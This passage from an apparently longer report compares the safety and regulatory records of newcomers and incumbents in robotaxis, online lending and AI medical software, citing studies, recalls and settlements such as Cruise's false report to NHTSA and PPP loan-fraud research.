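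Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower than human drivers | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
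| All cities studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin result in the IIHS study probably means little, because Waymo only began limited service there in 2024, the study's last year. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The two columns measure different things, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. After that adjustment, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times as many as in Los Angeles. IIHS also looked at injury crashes across all four cities and found 81% fewer, almost exactly what Waymo reports, which lends some support to the San Francisco figure.

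Waymo has had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark. Some recent cases may be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles, and much smaller (48%) for rear-end crashes. This would make sense if the software rarely runs red lights but can't do much about an inattentive driver behind the car.

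### Waymo's staged release and its recalls

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2017 Waymo invited selected residents of Phoenix to ride with a safety driver in the car, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Passengers could not take freeway trips until late 2025. This approach exposes few people to each new fault, but it is slow. Waymo took eleven years to open its first public driverless service. A start-up with ten months of cash could not have taken that long, so a rich parent probably mattered a great deal in this respect.

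A good safety record at one stage of deployment may not carry over to the next. Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets, and its most public failures of 2026 were on freeways. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. State officials called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled its whole fleet, which Rivers (2026) puts at 4,488 cars in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

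Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, but it had no remedy ready when it filed the recall. It filed another recall the same day over police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to this second recall. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that fault two weeks before it filed the recall.

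The school-bus problem is more worrying, because Waymo thought it had solved it. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said that corrective software had reached every car by 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the November date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's fleet has grown quickly, so the later incidents don't prove that the update was useless, but they show that updating a whole fleet overnight helps only if the new software fixes the fault. Federal investigators are separately examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

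These failures happen in unusual situations, which barely affect a comparison of average crash rates. Some of the new airlines of the 1980s may have had the same weakness, handling ordinary flights well and rare emergencies badly. Waymo's cars are clearly much safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most, but it is less certain how well they will do in places and conditions they seldom encounter.

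### Cruise and the crash it did not fully report

Cruise began in San Francisco in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. Cruise started driverless rides in the city in September 2021. It took three years less to reach that point than Waymo had taken in Phoenix, counting from the start of each project. By 2023 Cruise also had permits in Phoenix and was exploring Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Its detection system failed to register that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

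Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told officials, and filed the firm's findings with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees had heard that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, including some who were about to brief regulators. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw only a clip that stopped just before the robotaxi hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed their car for the whole accident.

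Cruise also had to send NHTSA, within a day, a written account of the crash and what happened after it. The account left out the dragging, although Cruise gave the agency the full video that afternoon. Cruise's ten-day report also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.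 Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement for three years. The admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

The crash is weak evidence that Cruise's cars were dangerous. It was the first time one had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. Human drivers would be expected to injure one or two pedestrians over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. The 50 Cruise crashes in the IIHS study don't give a reliable crash rate. Dividing them by those five million miles gives 10 per million, far above the human rate, but the crashes happened over four years and include supervised tests, and the mileage may not cover all of that driving. Nobody outside the company can say whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than people do.

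### What General Motors did and did not prevent

GM owned about 79% of Cruise and had dealt with NHTSA for decades. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges that it had concealed a deadly ignition-switch defect from the agency, so it had more reason than most companies to know the consequences of an incomplete report.

That knowledge seems to have reached Cruise too late. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says almost nothing about GM. The law firm's one clue is that Cruise first described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA "at the urging of GM". This suggests that the parent's experience helped once somebody used it, but it doesn't show whether GM's managers knew about the earlier omissions or could have stopped them.

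Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. Incumbents often give a new unit this freedom so it can move faster, but at Cruise that freedom may have kept out the people who knew how to deal with a safety regulator. An incumbent that wants a subsidiary to benefit from its experience probably has to give up some speed, for example by having its own safety staff approve every crash report.

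After the suspension, GM took more control of Cruise. GM's general counsel became one of Cruise's presidents, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved its engineers to driver assistance. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Losing the permit did far more damage than the $500,000 penalty, which supports the view that one accident can end a newcomer even when its parent is rich. GM survived without much trouble, so the accident threatened Cruise's future much more than GM's.

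### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber is hard to classify as an incumbent or a newcomer. By 2018 it was a leading seller of rides, the market where it hoped to use driverless cars, but it was new to building and testing vehicles. On 18 March that year, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The company had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency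 braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The operator in the driving seat was watching a television programme on a phone.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It did little to check whether its operators were paying attention, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Watching a machine that nearly always works is tedious, and an operator working alone has nobody in the car to notice when their attention drifts.

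The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and there was no way to resolve conflicting commands to the brakes. The newcomer went without safety equipment it had bought from an incumbent because relying on one system was easier than making two work together. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but even a system half as good would have been valuable.

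Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles in automated mode by then. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 85 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would have had about a 3% chance of causing a death over that distance. One death can't establish a rate, but given the Board's findings as well, bad luck is a poor explanation. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and left Volvo's braking on. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, and it now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app.

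### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). It started removing the monitors from the cars in January 2026. At first it put them in a car that followed behind (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026), and later it relied on remote operators who could take control when necessary.

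In June 2026 Tesla had 18 crashes in the federal data and Waymo had about 697, but Waymo was running roughly 3,000 cars and Tesla only 14 without a monitor on board. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reports these figures and notes that other drivers caused most of Tesla's crashes. Tesla has grown since, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 crashes, 19 with monitors and 24 without. Tesla's cars without monitors had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September.

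Tesla's 24 crashes in two million miles come to about 12 per million, more than nine times Waymo's rate of 1.28, but the comparison is unfair because Tesla's figure includes every crash it had to report, while Waymo's includes only those that a person would have reported to the police. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a pothole hit at 5 mph and a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph among Tesla's filings. If 22% of the 24 crashes met the IIHS standard, as in the earlier data, about five would count, for a rate of 2.6 per million. With only five crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8, which is better than Waymo's, to nearly 6, which is worse than that of human drivers. The proportion that meets the standard may also be higher now that the rules exclude more scrapes. The claim in Motorhead's title therefore goes beyond the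 evidence, at least for the robotaxis.

Tesla's own claims are no more informative. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company told investors in July that its cars had driven that distance without monitors and without a notable incident. Human drivers would average one or two police-reportable crashes over 380,000 miles and would have none about a fifth of the time, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have produced the same result. There is also no agreed definition of "notable".

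The monitored miles don't help much either. By July Tesla's passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles, all but 380,000 of them with a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The monitored cars had nineteen crashes in about 2.1 million miles, or 9 per million. That is a little below the driverless figure, but the gap could well be chance. A monitor may also prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so this rate reflects the human and the software together, whereas Waymo's published miles have no human driver.

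Remote operators were driving in five of Tesla's crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, observes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but NHTSA collects reports of crashes, so takeovers that ended safely would not appear. Motorhead found that none of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a human driving remotely at the time of a crash, which is a more telling comparison. Tesla seems to depend on remote driving in situations that its competitors' cars handle differently, and its operators have sometimes driven badly.

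In September Tesla began to carry passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. On the same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is also deciding whether to fully investigate a petition's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Tesla's long experience as a carmaker may have helped it design and build the Cybercab quickly, but there is no sign so far that this experience has made its robotaxis drive more safely than Waymo's.

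### Carmakers that kept a human in charge

Most established carmakers have avoided robotaxis or given them up. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly backed, in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. GM gave similar reasons when it stopped funding Cruise. Ford and GM now concentrate on Level 2 systems, which they can sell now to their existing customers. These systems are a sustaining innovation for them, while a robotaxi service would have been a new and expensive business. Their stated reasons were mostly about money and time, so their withdrawal is only weak evidence that incumbents care more about safety.

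A Level 2 system also leaves most of the responsibility with the driver, although the Benavides verdict against Tesla shows that a jury may still hold the carmaker partly responsible. Mercedes's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused, and it limited the American version to freeway traffic below about 40 mph. GM and Ford, whose customers remain responsible, let their systems run at full freeway speed. This difference is consistent with companies taking fewer risks when they must pay for the harm themselves, but the sample is too small to prove it. Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026 because too few buyers wanted it.

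Keeping a human in charge may protect the carmaker without making the public safer. IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much, which was also part of the problem in Tempe. In 2024, IIHS rated how well 14 partial systems keep drivers attentive. It rated 11 poor, including BlueCruise, and rated Super Cruise marginal, one grade higher. It also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. NHTSA is investigating BlueCruise after two crashes in early 2024, in which Fords using the system hit stationary cars on dark freeways and three people died.

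GM said in 2025 that its customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a reported crash attributed to the technology. That is much further than Waymo has driven, but the two figures measure different things. Super Cruise requires a human to supervise, so investigators can attribute a crash to the driver even if the system failed first. Freeways also have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers tend to switch the system off when conditions get difficult. A fair comparison would count all crashes with the system on or recently on, and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same freeways in similar weather.

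NHTSA could make such comparisons possible by requiring every company to report the miles its systems drive, with separate figures for freeways and for driving under human supervision. Companies with connected cars already collect much of this information. The rule would cost a small robotaxi company little compared with its cars, and it would let a careful newcomer prove its record to regulators and insurers instead of relying on a famous parent company.

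## Online lenders and banks under different rules

American banks and online lenders sell similar loans under different supervision, so lending is a good test of whether rules explain the differences between incumbents and newcomers. Federal examiners work at the largest banks all year, and smaller banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. Most online lenders aren't banks. State regulators license them and are their main supervisors, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the regulators' national association. An online lender can also work through a partner bank, which formally makes the loans while the online firm finds and scores the customers.

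The test is imperfect because some online lenders are old companies. Quicken Loans, the largest online lender in the main mortgage studies, opened in 1985, so those studies compare lending methods and kinds of regulation more than they compare new firms with old ones.

### How much of the growth came from lighter rules

Nonbank lenders nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied why in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017). They found that banks lent less in places where local banks had come under heavier regulation, for example after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision and moved its banks to another regulator. Nonbank lenders partly filled the gap. Using a model of the whole mortgage market, they estimate that regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the nonbanks' growth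 and technology for roughly 30%.

These figures cover all nonbank mortgage lenders, and online lenders made only about a quarter of nonbank loans in 2015. Technology probably explains more of the online lenders' growth than of nonbank growth overall. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, so their customers seem to have been paying for convenience.

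The 60% figure is evidence about growth and doesn't show whether that growth was harmful. The rules on banks may have been preventing bad loans, and the business moved to firms that were free to make them. Or the rules may have been expensive and done little to make loans safer. Either way, a regulator who tightens the rules on banks alone may move lending elsewhere instead of making it safer. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the study, argued in a lecture that any analysis of such a policy has to cover its effects on banks and nonbanks together.

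### Defaults and discrimination in mortgages

Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), found that online lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% (roughly ten days) faster than other lenders. This speed did not lead to more defaults, which are one measure of harm. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many borrowers with low savings or weak credit, online lenders' default rate was about 25% lower than other lenders', after adjusting for the features of each loan.

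However, the FHA sets standards for the loans it insures, whoever makes them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many other mortgages, do the same and can make a lender buy back a defective loan. So online lenders avoided most banking rules but not the main rules on the loans. Their good record fits the view that online lenders and banks perform similarly when their products must meet the same standards.

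*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used the same system to look for discrimination. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the risk of default for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table pose the same credit risk to the lender, so that risk can't justify charging one of them more. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than comparable white borrowers, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total.

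On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones, but it was smaller at online lenders for FHA loans made in 2009–15 and FHA refinancing in 2018–19. Software can't react to an applicant's face, but it can still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

### Suspicious loans during the pandemic

The online lenders' record was much worse in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders gave small businesses $793 billion of government-backed loans in 2020 and 2021. The government guaranteed each loan in full and forgave it if the business met certain conditions, mainly that it spend the money on wages. Lenders earned a fee for each loan and had to make few checks. A lender that approved a loan to a fake business would usually lose nothing, so even a rich lender had as little reason to be careful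 as a judgment-proof one.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for four main signs of false applications:

- The business was not properly registered.
- Several businesses gave the same home address.
- The loan implied implausibly high pay. Loans were normally worth two and a half months of payroll, so a one-person business that borrowed $20,833 was claiming pay of $100,000 a year.
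- The number of jobs differed greatly from what the business had told another government programme.

These signs were concentrated in certain online lenders, and seven further measures showed the same pattern. Online lenders' loans were three times as likely as banks' to show red flags, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. Nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were online lenders, Banking Dive reports. By 2021, suspicious lending by online lenders was four times its level at the start of the programme. American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans* reports that an earlier version of the study estimated that all lenders together had made about 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion. The $76 billion is nearly a tenth of the money lent.

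A red flag isn't proof of fraud, since two honest businesses can share a residential address. Some online lenders attacked the study's data and methods and pressed the university not to release it. Griffin (2022) told Congress that he also runs a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud, which gives him some interest in the subject. But so many separate red flags are unlikely to point to the same lenders by accident.

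Customer mix is a more serious complication. More than 90% of large banks' lending under the programme went to existing customers, compared with about 30% for online lenders, according to Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*. If 4% of applications from existing customers and 20% of those from new customers were suspicious, and both kinds of lender screened equally badly, a bank with 90% existing customers would have a suspicious rate of 5.6%. An online lender with 30% would have a rate of 15.2%, nearly three times as high, without being any less careful.

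This selection effect could explain much of the average gap, but it doesn't easily explain why some online lenders did so much worse than others that also served mostly strangers. Griffin told American Banker that the large differences between lenders suggest their own practices mattered. A lender that automatically approves strangers also needs more checks than a bank that has held a customer's payroll account for ten years. Many of the warning signs were easy for software to find. A program can look up a business in a state register in seconds, or flag forty applicants with the same home address.

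### Who would have gone without

The same automation brought loans to businesses that banks were not serving. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that online lenders made about 17% of the programme's loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. Lenders faced no credit risk, so fear of default could not justify turning these firms away. Differences in firms' performance, banking relationships, application behaviour and fraud rates did not fully explain the pattern either. Black-owned firms relied on online lenders most in places with more racial hostility, which suggests that some bank staff treated them unfairly.

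When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they also lent more to Black-owned firms. The benefit therefore seems to have come largely from automation, which incumbents could adopt too. Newcomers may still deserve credit for adopting it first, because a business that needed to pay its staff in April 2020 could not wait for its bank to install new software.

These benefits are hard to compare with the losses, because a fraudulent loan costs taxpayers money while the lack of a loan could close an honest business. In a memo, the House Small Business Committee (2022) noted that online lenders may be better than banks at making small loans, but urged Congress to weigh these gains against the risks. POGO, a watchdog group, took a similar view in its testimony, *The Promise and Peril of Fintech Companies in Small Business Lending Programs*, and called for safeguards that apply to every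 lender. Simple automated checks would probably have stopped many bad loans while excluding few honest firms, so the programme did not have to give up all fraud control to lend quickly.

### How banks check their models

From 2011, federal regulators asked banks to manage the risk from mathematical models as they would any other risk. A bank was to keep an inventory of its models, have people independent of a model's builders validate it, and monitor it once it was in use. Suppose a bank builds a model to score credit-card applicants. The inventory records what the model is for and who is responsible for it. The validators test its assumptions and data, and try it on applicants who weren't in the data used to build it. If the model predicts that 3% of a group will default and 5% do, monitoring should reveal the error, and the bank can adjust the model or stop using it. The validators also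 need enough authority to force a change, which regulators call "effective challenge".

Federal regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps these ideas but applies them more loosely. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Previously, the Federal Reserve set no minimum size and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) used $1 billion, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier with extra controls. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

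The new text also says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But a bank that skips validation and has not yet had such a problem now has less to fear from examiners, unless they judge the omission itself to be unsafe.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must still control them under their general duty to manage risk, and regulators plan to ask for comments on them, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, gave its examiners a framework for these systems. The OCC (2026) calls them "Super Intelligence", a term it takes from a presidential order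 and also applies to ordinary AI.

Under the framework, a bank's controls may depend on what would happen if a system failed, rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can send payments may need tighter limits than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. For riskier uses, a person might approve each action in advance, or monitor the system and be able to stop it.

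The framework doesn't create enforceable standards either, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But banks usually follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) points out. They know that the same examiners will be back, so familiarity with regulators could make an incumbent careful even where no rule requires it. This effect would weaken if examiners had less power to object, a concern raised in Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, which reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

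### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

An online lender outside this system may face no detailed demands about its models until something goes wrong. Earnest, a student lender founded in 2013, settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* details the allegations, which Earnest denied.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college. Two people with the same income and debts could get different offers because of how well other students at their colleges had repaid their loans, and this was more likely to hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder. Some of its rejection letters gave the wrong reason. Staff had to pick a reason from a menu that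 left out some of the model's factors, and when the software failed to generate a reason, an employee had to work one out without being able to see how the model had produced the result.

The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received any. Earnest also designed a later model to reproduce earlier decisions that the state considered arbitrary. Independent validation might have caught many of these problems, since an outsider would probably have asked why the score included a college's default rate.

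Navient, one of the largest student-loan companies, bought Earnest in late 2017. Earnest's refusal rule for immigrants stayed in place for more than five years under Navient. Like General Motors with Cruise, Navient did not reliably pass on the caution that people expect of incumbents.

The settlement requires Earnest to do much of what regulators ask of large banks, but in a stricter form.

| | Large bank under the 2026 guidance | Earnest under the settlement |
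|---|---|---|
| List of models | Described as common practice | Required at least yearly, with training data, parameters and test results |
| Testing | Validation, generally before first use, with rigour suited to the risk | Fair-lending tests every year and after events such as a model update |
| Who is responsible | The bank decides, but reviewers need independence and influence | An oversight team with a named chairperson |
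| Reports to officials | Examiners can ask to see the bank's work | A first compliance report, then annual reports for three years |
| If the firm ignores it | No criticism for that alone | The state can go to court |

On paper, Earnest now has firmer duties over its lending models than a bank with a trillion dollars in assets. But those duties apply only to Earnest, cover fair lending rather than every kind of model error, and came years after the alleged harm began. Other online lenders must obey the same federal law as banks, which forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Enforcement of that law depends increasingly on the states because federal enforcement has shrunk, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*.

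State regulators are starting to check AI use before harm occurs. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulators' association published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes AI oversight becoming a routine part of supervising nonbank firms too. If states ask banks and online lenders the same questions, researchers could see whether any gap between them shrinks, which would be a better test than any available now.

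### Partner banks and the missing money at Synapse

A partnership should in principle combine a newcomer's technology with a bank's controls, but each firm may leave the checking to the other. This went badly at Synapse, a start-up that connected financial apps to banks. Customers put money into apps such as Yotta, and Synapse placed it in pooled accounts at several banks, including Evolve Bank & Trust. The banks held the money but relied on Synapse's records to know how much each customer owned.

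Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month Evolve lost access to Synapse's systems and froze payments, which left more than 100,000 people unable to use about $265 million of their money. The court-appointed trustee, a former head of the FDIC, found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Synapse and the banks blamed one another. Many customers had believed that federal deposit insurance protected them, but it covers bank failures, and no bank had failed.

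Poor record-keeping, not AI, caused this disaster, but the division of work is similar when a bank relies on an online firm's scoring model. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance warns that a seller might withhold the code, data or methods behind a model, and advises the bank to validate the model anyway. A small bank that earns fees from a partner's loans may not have the staff to do that, and may not want to find a problem.

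Examiners found weaknesses at Evolve in 2023, and in June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to improve its oversight of financial-technology partners. The regulator had identified problems in the relevant area but still did not prevent the loss. The following month, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC asked the public about such partnerships in their *Request for Information on Bank-Fintech Arrangements* (2024). In September the FDIC proposed that banks keep accurate records of who owns the money in pooled accounts and check the balances daily. With such records, the banks could at least have found the shortfall while it was small.

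Rich firms can fail in the same way. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in 2019 despite warnings that the system for handling disputes wasn't ready. Their contract let Apple seek $25 million from Goldman for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, so postponing the launch could have been expensive for the bank. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered the two companies to pay more than $89 million, partly because Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of customer disputes and Goldman had mishandled many of those it received. Goldman was a 150-year-old bank but had never run a consumer credit card, so it was a newcomer to this market too.

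### Automated mistakes at established banks

Close supervision has not stopped the largest banks from harming customers with software. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for a long list of abuses. The bank had frozen more than a million accounts on suspicion of fraud because of a faulty automated filter, and those customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. It had also wrongly denied thousands of requests to ease mortgage terms, partly because of software errors, and some of those customers lost their homes. Much of this happened while the 2011 guidance was in force.

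Wells Fargo has tens of millions of customers, so these numbers don't show that its rate of harm was high. Enforcement records are also a poor basis for comparing rates of harm. Examiners find more problems at banks because they look more often, but most findings lead to corrections that stay confidential. An online lender's mistakes may go unnoticed for years and then appear in a public settlement. Depending on which effect is larger, published penalties could make either group look worse than it is.

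An online lender and an old bank have made much the same mistake with AI in customer service. Klarna, which lends to online shoppers, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision and apologised when it found it still needed the staff. Both could correct the error quickly because customers complained. A lending model that wrongly refuses people may draw few complaints, since they rarely know what a better model would have decided.

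AI agents that can move money can do more harm, and banking regulators are paying more attention to AI, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are also examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are fair. These policies affect safety as well as compensation, because a bank of any size would have less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if its contracts made customers bear the losses.

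## AI medical devices and health software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines some American health software before anyone can sell it and leaves the rest alone. Whether it examines a product depends mainly on what the product is for, and both start-ups and established companies make products of each kind. Health care is therefore another test of whether the rules matter more than the type of firm. The evidence is less direct than in lending, because the main studies count start-ups' trials or listed companies' recalls and don't compare newcomers with incumbents.

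### What the FDA reviews

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976. Most moderate-risk devices now reach the market by a route named after section 510(k) of the law. To get clearance, the manufacturer picks a device already on sale, called the predicate, and must convince the FDA that its own is "substantially equivalent". Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. A new type of device with no predicate can take a separate route, called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

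Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective human testing, meaning a trial that uses the device on new patients and tracks what happens to them. A company with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans can instead test it on a few hundred stored, already diagnosed scans. This shows whether the software recognises bleeding in those scans, but not whether doctors in a busy emergency department will act on its warnings or ignore them after repeated false alarms.

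Similarity can also weaken over successive products. If B is similar to A, and C is similar to B, C may still have little in common with A. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that a route designed for catheters and leg braces fails to account for the risks of AI. Newcomers and incumbents both use this route, though an incumbent can often cite its own earlier device as the predicate. The FDA's public list had over 1,250 AI devices by July 2025, up from 950 eleven months earlier, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

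In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, so they need no clearance at all:

- Administrative software, such as programs for billing, appointments and eligibility for insurance benefits.
- General wellness apps, such as those that encourage exercise or better sleep.
- Electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays data.
- Some tools that advise health professionals, provided that they don't analyse medical images and that the professional can check the basis for each recommendation.

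The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk apps. It usually doesn't review a general-purpose chatbot either if the maker doesn't market it for medical use, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

### How much start-ups test

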